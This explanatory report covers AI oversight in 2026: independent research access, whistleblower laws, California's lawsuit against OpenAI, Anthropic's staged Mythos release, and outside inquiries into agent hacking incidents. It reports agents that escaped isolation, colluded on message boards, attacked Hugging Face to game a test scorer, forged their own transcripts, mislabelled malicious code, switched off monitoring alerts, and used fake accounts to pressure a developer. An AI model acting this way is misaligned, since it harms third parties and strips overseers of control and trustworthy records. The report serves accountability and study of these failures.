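Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that the company edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the categories it reviewed in each study. It also removed one question from Oxford's results because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading answers. Anthropic had no other say over the findings, and the independent researchers could publish results that embarrassed it.

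Those numbers are small, but the categories withheld for safety described how people got around Anthropic's safeguards. There is good reason not to publish instructions for doing that. But an overseer would want that information, and a trusted researcher could perhaps read it without publishing it.

Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, and the sample left out business customers and software developers who connect to Claude directly. The researchers also couldn't check Claude's answers against the conversations. They first tested their questions on a public set of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Anthropic's data.

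The privacy protections seem to have worked. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and couldn't. Anthropic wants to expand the program but found it slow and expensive to run. So far it is a good way to study how people use AI, but outsiders wouldn't learn much from it about a company's mistakes, because the company still picks the data.

### Protection for employees

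An employee may know about a danger before any outsider does. California's SB 53 has protected some employees of frontier developers since January 2026. Developers can't use contracts or company policies to stop these employees from disclosing catastrophic risks or violations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Employees need reasonable cause to believe they are reporting such a problem, so an honest mistake shouldn't cost them the protection.

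Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The company must tell the employee every month what it is doing about her report, and give its officers and directors a summary every quarter. This makes it harder for a manager to suppress a warning. If OpenAI staff had used such a channel for the warnings that executives reportedly dismissed, the directors should have heard about them within about three months.

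Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the rules as protecting people who go to their employer or a regulator, so an employee who calls a newspaper takes a bigger risk. A California employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and CalMatters notes that she can recover her attorney's fees if she wins, which matters a lot when she is suing a company with billions of dollars.

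Other states offer employees weaker protections than California or start later. Illinois will ban retaliation from January 2027 under an older state whistleblower law, according to LegiScan. New York's RAISE Act has no employee protections like California's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. An early federal draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have protected employees nationwide while restricting state AI laws for three years, according to the same group's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

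### California takes OpenAI to court

A state attorney general doesn't supervise AI companies from day to day but can ask a judge to force them to change. California's and Delaware's attorneys general had unusual influence over OpenAI because it began as a nonprofit and states oversee charities. In 2025 they used that influence to get conditions on its restructuring, including the safety committee's powers. They couldn't have made the same demands of an ordinary company like Google.

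Someone still has to check that OpenAI meets those conditions. According to the Economic Security Project, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition has asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to examine whether the foundation's governance and its compliance with the agreement protect well enough against conflicts of interest.

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. Later that month he subpoenaed OpenAI for information. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the inquiry also covers other cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models.

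California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The defendants are its business and the nonprofit foundation that controls it, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The foundation was supposed to keep the business safe.

The suit makes two main claims. The first is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large, such as factory fumes filling a town. The second is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair and fraudulent business practices, by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards and misleading people about its safety. Bonta's office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable," according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

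The complaint covers much more than Hugging Face. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that it alleges OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that some of them got into foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. According to the Associated Press, Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If a court accepts that account, that would weaken one of the best arguments for self-supervision, which is that OpenAI watches its models closely.

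OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out has some merit. TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar attacks by their own models. But that is a better reason to investigate the other companies than to drop the case, and Bonta said in September that his office was looking at Anthropic too.

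The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. The complaint describes OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information," along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and has responded to the requests. A judge can settle this kind of dispute by ordering a company to hand over documents, which a researcher or an auditor can't do.

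California is asking the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and use secure testing environments. It also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices in question and pay $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI, but a different way of counting could make them much larger. Either way, the changes to monitoring and testing would probably matter more than the penalties.

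These changes would be much like a regulator's rules, but they would apply to only one company, and only after its agents had attacked somebody. Earlier suits against OpenAI by at least eight states follow the same pattern, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous advice. Florida sued in June, in what its Attorney General's Office calls the first suit by a state against the company (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The prospect of such suits may make developers more careful, but courts are poorly suited to evaluating a model that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

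An attorney general is also subject to the industry's influence. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI-related investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus. To his credit, Bonta sued anyway, but a future attorney general might hesitate to upset companies that bring the state so much money.

### Giving ordinary people a say

Most people affected by AI are not specialists such as researchers or lawyers. A citizens' assembly is one way to include them in oversight. The organizers choose members by lottery so that the group roughly resembles the population, let them question experts, and ask them to vote on recommendations. Ireland convened one with 99 citizens before its 2018 referendum on abortion. The assembly recommended changing the constitution, but parliament had to call the referendum and voters made the decision.

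AI developers have tried looser forms of public input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. Later, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask almost 81,000 people in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. A company can learn things from these exercises that it wouldn't have thought of. But Anthropic organized both and didn't have to follow the answers, so they are closer to market research than to oversight.

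Opinion polls have a similar weakness. Someone who tells a pollster that the government should test AI hasn't had to decide how much to spend on testing, or what should happen to a useful model that fails. An assembly's main advantage over a poll is that it can spend several weekends on such questions.

Another option is to reserve seats for the public on a developer's board. Large German companies give workers' representatives up to half the seats on their supervisory boards, so a board can represent people other than investors. The public has no reserved seats among Anthropic's trustees or on the OpenAI Foundation's board. A public member would see documents that an assembly wouldn't, but she would probably have to keep them confidential, and the other directors could outvote her.

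The most ambitious idea is for the public to own some AI. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a language model whose weights and training methods anyone can study. California's SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster at the University of California for start-ups and researchers. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, the state has yet to create the consortium behind it.

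Publicly owned computers would let researchers run experiments on open models without asking a company for credits or worrying about losing their accounts. They would also help train people who could later work as auditors or regulators. But they wouldn't give anyone the right to inspect Claude or ChatGPT. And a government that built its own frontier model would need an overseer as much as OpenAI does.

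### Who would have noticed the missing filters?

Probably none of this would have caught the lapse in Anthropic's biological weapons filters during the eleven months it lasted. A researcher with a safe harbor would have tested the public version of Claude and found that its filters worked. The usage-data pilot drew only on consumer accounts. Bonta would have had no victim to prompt an investigation, and Anthropic's employees apparently didn't know about the problem.

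The contractors themselves were the people most likely to notice, because any who asked a forbidden question might have seen an answer that a filter should have blocked. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a covered employee as one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents." A contractor who rates chatbot answers for an outside vendor probably doesn't qualify. Legislators could fix this fairly easily by opening the anonymous reporting channels to contractors and protecting those who use them.

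## The case for releasing a powerful model in stages

Everyone missed the gap in Anthropic's filters for eleven months, and the next such mistake may also go unnoticed for a long time. One way to limit the damage is to let fewer people use the model. In a staged release, the developer gives a new model to a small group, watches what happens, and adds more users when it thinks that is safe.

A narrow release makes misuse harder, because a criminal needs access to the model before he can use it. It also gives defenders time to fix weaknesses. Suppose a new model can find a security hole in the software that hospitals use to store patient records. If the company that makes the software gets the model three months before everyone else, it can find the hole, fix it and send out an update before attackers can use the model to look for it.

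Problems with the model itself may also appear while only a few hundred people are using it. The developer can then add safeguards or withdraw the model, if it has kept the weights on its own servers. But a bank's security staff use a model differently from teenagers or thieves, so a first stage without problems is only weak evidence that the public release will go well.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

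The best-known early example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Because OpenAI published the weights, it couldn't recall a version after releasing it.

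Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, described a more reversible approach in his 2022 paper on "structured access." The developer keeps the weights and offers the model only through an interface, so it can set different rules for different users and cut off anyone who breaks them. OpenAI had already offered GPT-3 this way in 2020.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would give only to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

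One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. The software's maintainers had fixed all of these flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

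Anthropic said it had no safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing these abilities. These safeguards are hard to build because a request to find a security flaw in a program can look the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

Some experts thought the announcement was overblown. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the bugs that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Recognizing a bug that someone has already described is probably easier than finding it. Still, if small models can do part of this work, withholding one big model gives defenders less time than Anthropic suggested. Schneier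 called the launch "very much a PR play," but also thought the people panicking about its implications were right.

### Who got it

Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations.

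On June 2, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, which would bring the total to around 200. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the new group covered industries with little presence in the first, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

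Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners*. 9to5Mac (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they include Samsung and NATO. There may be a good reason for the secrecy, since thieves could use a list of members to work out where to look for access to the model. But the public also can't tell which hospitals or power companies got help.

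Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The two hundred members are at most about one in a thousand of those, so most were left out. Those left out still benefit somewhat, because a hospital that never uses Mythos is safer when Microsoft fixes Windows. But those fixes don't protect the unusual software in the hospital's medical devices, which was Schneier's worry.

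The limits on access also failed almost immediately. The Next Web reports that a small group of unauthorized users in a private online forum got into Mythos around the time of the launch.

### Thousands of flaws and few fixes

In the program's first weeks, up to May 22, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

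Outsiders can't check most of this, because publishing the details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which six independent security firms did most of the checking. The model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. The firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, examined 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating.

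This partly answers Schneier's complaint that Anthropic hadn't published a false-alarm rate. About one report in ten was wrong, which is quite good for this kind of work. Agreement on severity looks lower than the 89% Anthropic reported in April, but the two figures come from different samples and may not measure the same thing.

Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about 530 serious bugs, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic points out that many of the reports were recent and that it may have missed some fixes, but it admits it was adding to an overloaded system.

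A head start helps only defenders who can repair what they find. Large companies can assign engineers to repairs, but a volunteer who maintains a free program may just get a longer list of problems. The narrow release did what its supporters hope for by revealing the shortage of people to fix bugs while only about 50 organizations were using the model. It provides less evidence about whether early users catch faults in the model itself, because Anthropic's updates describe flaws in other people's software and don't mention any fault in Mythos that a partner discovered.

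The length of the head start is also hard to predict. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. On September 1, less than five months after Glasswing began, OpenAI put Astra in its top danger category for hacking. OpenAI is only one company, but defenders had to worry about a second developer's safeguards sooner than they might have planned.

### OpenAI's wider circle

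OpenAI gave far more people access to a model that, The Next Web reports, was less capable than Mythos at finding flaws. In April it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for defensive security work, to thousands of vetted defenders through its Trusted Access for Cyber program. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that OpenAI followed it with GPT-5.5-Cyber for what Altman called "critical cyber defenders."

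This approach can reach a small security firm that would never be included in a list of 50 organizations. But with thousands of users, there is a greater chance that one is dishonest or has had a password stolen. Wider access is easier to justify for a model that can do less damage, so the two companies may have made reasonable choices about different models.

Anthropic has since moved much closer to OpenAI's approach. In August it widened access to Mythos 5 through security companies and its own Cyber Verification Program, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Since October, that program has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

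- Defense Access is for work such as analyzing malware and responding to attacks. Individuals with a paid subscription can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access is for organizations that break into systems with the owner's permission, with up to 75 approved users each.
- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and flight software, with up to 25 users each.

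Each tier includes Mythos models and loosens the safeguards by a different amount. Anthropic normally keeps users' data so that it can look for misuse. Under this system, a freelance bug hunter can apply for a newer Mythos model eight months after Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for all but about 50 organizations. He still has to prove his identity, but a staged release is meant to widen access gradually in this way.

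### The White House objects

At the end of April, before the June expansion, Anthropic wanted to expand access from roughly 50 organizations to 120. An unnamed official told the Wall Street Journal that the White House opposed this, The Next Web reports. The official's reasons were that more users meant more risk of misuse, and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve them without slowing service for the federal government, including the National Security Agency.

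The second reason, which has little to do with safety, is that the government was itself a customer that wanted good service while it was deciding who else could be a customer. It was working on a way for more federal agencies to use Mythos, even though the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Transformer notes that the White House had no specific legal authority to block the expansion and no threshold for when to do so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but it was already on bad terms with parts of the administration. Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* reports that Anthropic complied, and that the European Union had been pressing it to give important European companies access.

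About five weeks later, Anthropic announced a larger expansion than the one the White House had opposed. It attributed the expansion to several weeks of close work with the government and others, but did not explain what had changed officials' minds.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime," according to Transformer. A license normally comes from a law that says who can get one. Here an official's objection had much the same effect, but companies that wanted access had no formal way to apply or complain. Neil Chilson, another critic whom Mowshowitz cites, thinks such informal decisions can be even worse than formal regulation because they favor people with connections.

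Ball developed the idea in June in *Leviathan Waking* (2026), after the government had used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He asks readers to imagine a country with a large drug industry but no Food and Drug Administration, where officials boast that they don't license drugs. Then a drug company comes forward with a warning. The comparison is useful because it puts some of the blame on the missing institution. An official with no procedure to follow will probably make one up under pressure. Ball took a job at OpenAI that same week (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*), but he had made the licensing remark more than a month earlier.

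### Who should choose the defenders?

The main criticism of Glasswing is that one company chose who could use the model to defend themselves. JPMorganChase got it on the first day, while other banks had to ask. Tanabe (2026), in *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?*, considers restricted access a rational way for a developer to manage risk, but warns that it may divide users and leave those without access less competitive. She advises governments to use diplomacy to secure access, which shows that a company's choice of customers can be a political matter.

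Anthropic also had business ties to some of the organizations it picked. Google invested $10 billion in Anthropic the same month it became a launch partner. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. All three belong on any sensible list, because so much of the world depends on their software. But Anthropic published only a general description of the partners it wanted, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had turned down a company with equally important software and no such ties.

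Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that the public was relieved but had no protection, because no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model to everyone.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that no public body was ready to choose. The European Commission's enforcement powers didn't begin until August. The White House had no published rules, and when it got involved, one of its concerns was its own service. If Anthropic had waited for a suitable institution, the flaws in OpenBSD and Linux would have stayed unfixed longer. Anthropic also suggested in April that an independent body with members from government and industry might be best placed to do this work in the medium term.

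This is a good defense of the decision to choose partners in April, but a much weaker one of choosing them without published criteria, since a company can publish criteria without waiting for a government to create an agency. It also gets weaker with time, because by December Anthropic had run restricted access for eight months and was still making most of the decisions itself.

### Making staged access accountable

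A small Portuguese company that makes software for hospital ventilators might want to test that software with a restricted model. Five things would help the company get a fair decision.

With published criteria, the company could tell in advance whether it qualified. An outside panel would include people who don't work for the developer, such as a hospital security expert who understands ventilators. If the panel refused, it would give reasons, and the company could fix the problems. The company could also appeal to someone who hadn't made the first decision. The restriction would have a review date, when the developer would have to justify keeping it or let more people in.

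Impostors such as spies could use the criteria to decide which papers to forge, and the reasons for a rejection to improve their next application. Anthropic's program handles the first problem fairly well by favoring evidence that can be checked independently, such as a public registry. To address the second, a developer could give its reasons to the panel instead of to a suspicious applicant.

Anthropic has adopted some of these measures since April.

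| | Project Glasswing at launch | Cyber Verification Program, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Only a general description | Yes, with detailed evidence for Red Team Access |
| Outside panel | None announced | None; the US government helps review applications for the top tier |
| Reasons for refusal | None promised | None promised |
| Appeal | None announced | None, but applicants can reapply to Anthropic after seven days |
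| Date for review | A public report within 90 days | None |

The criteria are the main improvement because a firm that reads them knows what to prepare. For example, a small firm that tests other companies' security can get Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers, and can show public information about its services and proof of recent work.

The grounds for refusing an organization access are less clear than they were. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed general reasons why an organization might not qualify, such as the risk that someone could force it to hand over access, or that it mainly served military, intelligence or police customers. The December version omits this list. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

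OpenAI has published requirements for Trusted Access too, but its process for refusals seems to be worse. In a forum thread titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complained that OpenAI kept rejecting him even though his identity check had succeeded and Anthropic had approved him at once. OpenAI's support staff replied that they couldn't explain or override the result, and that the program "does not support retries or appeals." They later took up his case in a private support ticket. This is one person's experience, and the thread is undated, so OpenAI may have changed the process since. But a defender who is rejected because of a software error needs a way to get a person to review the case.

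Neither company has an outside panel. The US government's role in Anthropic's top tier is a poor substitute, because the government uses these models itself and may have its own reasons for wanting a foreign applicant to wait. A panel with members from several countries and industries would be more credible, though Anthropic would need to be able to trust them with sensitive information about applicants.

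The missing review date matters most for the organizations admitted first. Anthropic now warns applicants that running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify them for the top tier, and that they must show why the tier below isn't enough. But Project Glasswing members move into the top tier automatically and need no new approval for current models.

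## What outsiders can learn after an incident

A staged release couldn't have protected Hugging Face, because most of the agents that attacked it in July 2026 ran on a model that OpenAI says it never intended to release. After an accident like that, the developer holds nearly all the evidence needed to find out what happened. OpenAI invited outside researchers to look at some of it. People disagree about whether an inquiry on those terms can establish more than the company is willing to share.

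### The breach

In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. It meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI did not realize the hackers were its own models until a week or more after the agents first misbehaved. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

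### Six days at OpenAI

On July 29, METR and OpenAI agreed on terms for an outside inquiry. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working for METR under contract. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that they took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, except for a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms.

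The outsiders planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. When they asked for more, they got about 200 others and, late on the last day, a full copy of the agents' message board. In their first draft, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

OpenAI invited the investigators back on August 5 and 6, and they checked how much their transcripts were missing. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and found that 15 were about the attack on Hugging Face. They then searched their transcripts for the agents that had written those 15 and were able to match three of the messages. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It invited the investigators a third time, on August 15 and 16, and gave them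 about 1,200 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that used the board. The combined set of about 1,300 covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

These visits illustrate how a company's choice of records can hide important information, even unintentionally. The investigators didn't learn until their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts contained these forgeries, which were all small tests as far as the investigators could tell. If OpenAI hadn't asked them back, the public report would probably have lacked one of its most important findings.

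OpenAI deserves credit for the third invitation, but the investigators couldn't have insisted on it. On August 3, they had proposed a fuller dataset but said they could go ahead without it. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because collecting the data would take much longer.

### One AI judging another

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (fragments of words), so the three investigators couldn't read them in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same OpenAI model that powered about 5% of the attackers. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators checked where they could but largely had to trust.

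Some of Sol's mistakes were ordinary. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol's leniency toward the attacking agents is more worrying. One of them used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labeled it a harmless diagnostic. The Sol agent that summarized the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent to look again, it suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

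Wijk and colleagues didn't catch Sol lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. They also ran out of time to read much of what some of their searches turned up, including the final search for agents evading security checks.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, readers asked whether the investigators could have used Claude or an open-weight model. Using one would have been a sensible precaution. Sending the transcripts to Anthropic would have exposed OpenAI's secrets to a competitor, but an open-weight model could have run on OpenAI's own machines. It might have been worse at reading the transcripts, though it would have been less similar to the agents under investigation.

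Wijk and colleagues think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but no team of people could have covered this much material in the time available.

### What they found

The inquiry changed the public account of why the agents broke into Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI had reported that they did it to steal the solutions to the test, according to The Decoder. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, because of a fault that affected an estimated 30–40% of the test's target programs.

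The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway, partly because they were inclined to help their "peers." The investigators found no agent that had tried to warn a human, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

The investigators also asked whether the agents had been deceiving people. An AI that deceives its makers is a more serious warning than one that cheats on a test. In the cases they saw, agents that wanted to alter their transcripts were trying to fool the scorer. The investigators found few clear examples of agents deceiving people, such as the false label on the malicious code. But they couldn't rule out stronger ones, since good enough tampering would leave no trace in the transcript.

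They had a similar doubt about the message board. OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had broken into more of the company's systems and gained access that would probably have let them edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents changed much, but didn't have the records from those days. According to *Updates*, METR's list of publications, METR has since argued that companies should treat the tools that record AI behavior as critical to security.

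### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI published its own account on August 26, the same day the outside investigators published theirs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the lengths as 37 pages for OpenAI's report and 91 for the investigators'. OpenAI's report has the wider scope, describing events from before the attack until the days after it. The investigators' terms covered June 26 to July 13, and virtually all the transcripts they reviewed dated from July 7 or later.

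The division of work between the two reports also suited OpenAI, because outsiders examined the agents while the company examined its own conduct. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company says it investigated why its safeguards failed, and that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings. Wijk and colleagues didn't see that report before publication, and their terms excluded checking its claims, the safeguards and the planned fixes. So METR and Redwood could tell the public a lot about the agents' motives, but nothing about whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner.

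The descriptions of the main model show why outside checking matters. In its first disclosure in July, OpenAI called it a "pre-release model." By August it was being described as an internal prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. "Pre-release" may have been a loose way of saying "unreleased," but people would worry more about a model intended for release. Wijk and colleagues could only repeat what OpenAI told them about the model's purpose, and OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the model.

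Uninvited researchers then found something that neither report had fully addressed, according to Senator Blumenthal's office (2026). In a September 9 letter to Altman, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote that the researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site for weeks. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew about it by June.

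The letter lists accusations and questions, so it doesn't prove any of this. OpenAI had also said publicly on August 5 that its agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. But if the posts are genuine, the July attack was part of a longer pattern, and OpenAI's terms had barred the investigators from asking whether there was one.

### Measuring the inquiry against METR's own criteria

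On July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. METR wants the researchers to find out what drove the misbehavior and how training produced it.

Establishing whether a model is misaligned is harder than establishing what the agents did. As *If we had a misalignment warning shot* explains, a harmful action doesn't by itself prove misalignment, and researchers who looked more closely at alarming behavior have mostly found innocent explanations. An investigator would therefore want to rerun the same model with one thing changed. For example, she could give it a task it can actually complete and see whether it still tries to break out.

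The table sets the points in METR's proposal, as The Decoder and Wijk and colleagues describe them, against what the inquiry achieved.

| METR's proposal | The inquiry at OpenAI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the models | About 95% of the agents ran on the internal prototype and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | Met |
| Establish the conditions and safeguards | It covered the instructions and noted that hacking filters were off, but couldn't assess the safeguards | Partly met |
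| Follow the agents' reasoning | It did so through the transcripts, mostly with AI readers | Met |
| Look for deception and collusion | It documented the collusion in detail and found little deception of people, without ruling out more | Mostly met |
| Ask whether there was a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse | Outside the agreed scope | Missed |
| Trace the cause in training and judge the planned fixes | Outside the agreed scope | Missed |
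| Run the models and reproduce the behavior | The investigators couldn't use the main model | Missed |
| See complete transcripts | Nearly complete for one week | Mostly met |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers, in some depth | Met |
| Search the training data | Nothing on training was in scope | Missed |

METR wrote these ten criteria itself, so it could have set them low enough for its own inquiry to pass. The inquiry missed four of them, which makes the criteria more credible.

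It's also a somewhat harsh test for six days' work. METR acknowledges in its proposal that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner. The inquiry did well as a first look, but as of November 23, METR's list of publications included no fuller investigation of the breach.

The main obstacle to a second look is that investigators can't use the prototype. After the breach, OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access," and it told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was reasonable for a model that had just attacked another company. But encryption is reversible, so OpenAI could still let investigators run the model on an isolated machine.

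Blumenthal's letter cites warnings from safety researchers, including some who worked on this investigation, that technical changes in Astra could make future inquiries of this kind harder. The investigators at OpenAI learned about the agents' motives largely by reading their written reasoning. If a model does more of its reasoning in a form people can't read, even someone with every transcript may not be able to tell why it acted.

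### The inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's incidents show that outsiders can be useful before they publish anything. On July 30, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems three times during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

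Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious. So preparing for an outside review led the company to correct its own count. But METR had no part in choosing the 481 million transcripts, and Anthropic again relied on Claude to check Claude's behavior.

Anthropic wrote on August 31 that it was planning an independent review with METR. As of November 23, METR's list of publications included no report on the incidents. It included two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, which are a different kind of work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based one of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they expect future reviews to have different terms. The Indian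 Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the other, on automated research, as separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents.

Less than three months isn't long for a thorough investigation, so the silence may mean nothing. But the public has no expected date for a report and can't tell whether the inquiry is slow or has been abandoned.

In a separate incident, the outsider had its own records because AISI was running the test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. Both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realized someone was testing them.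 The answer matters because a model that behaves well only under observation isn't safe. Without AISI's evidence, the public might have heard only one explanation.

### What an accident board can do

When the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates a plane crash in the United States, it can subpoena documents and witnesses, so the airline doesn't decide which flight data investigators see. The NTSB is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, so it can say that the regulator approved something it shouldn't have. It must make its accident reports public. It can publish recommendations without the consent of airlines or manufacturers, although it can't order anyone to follow them.

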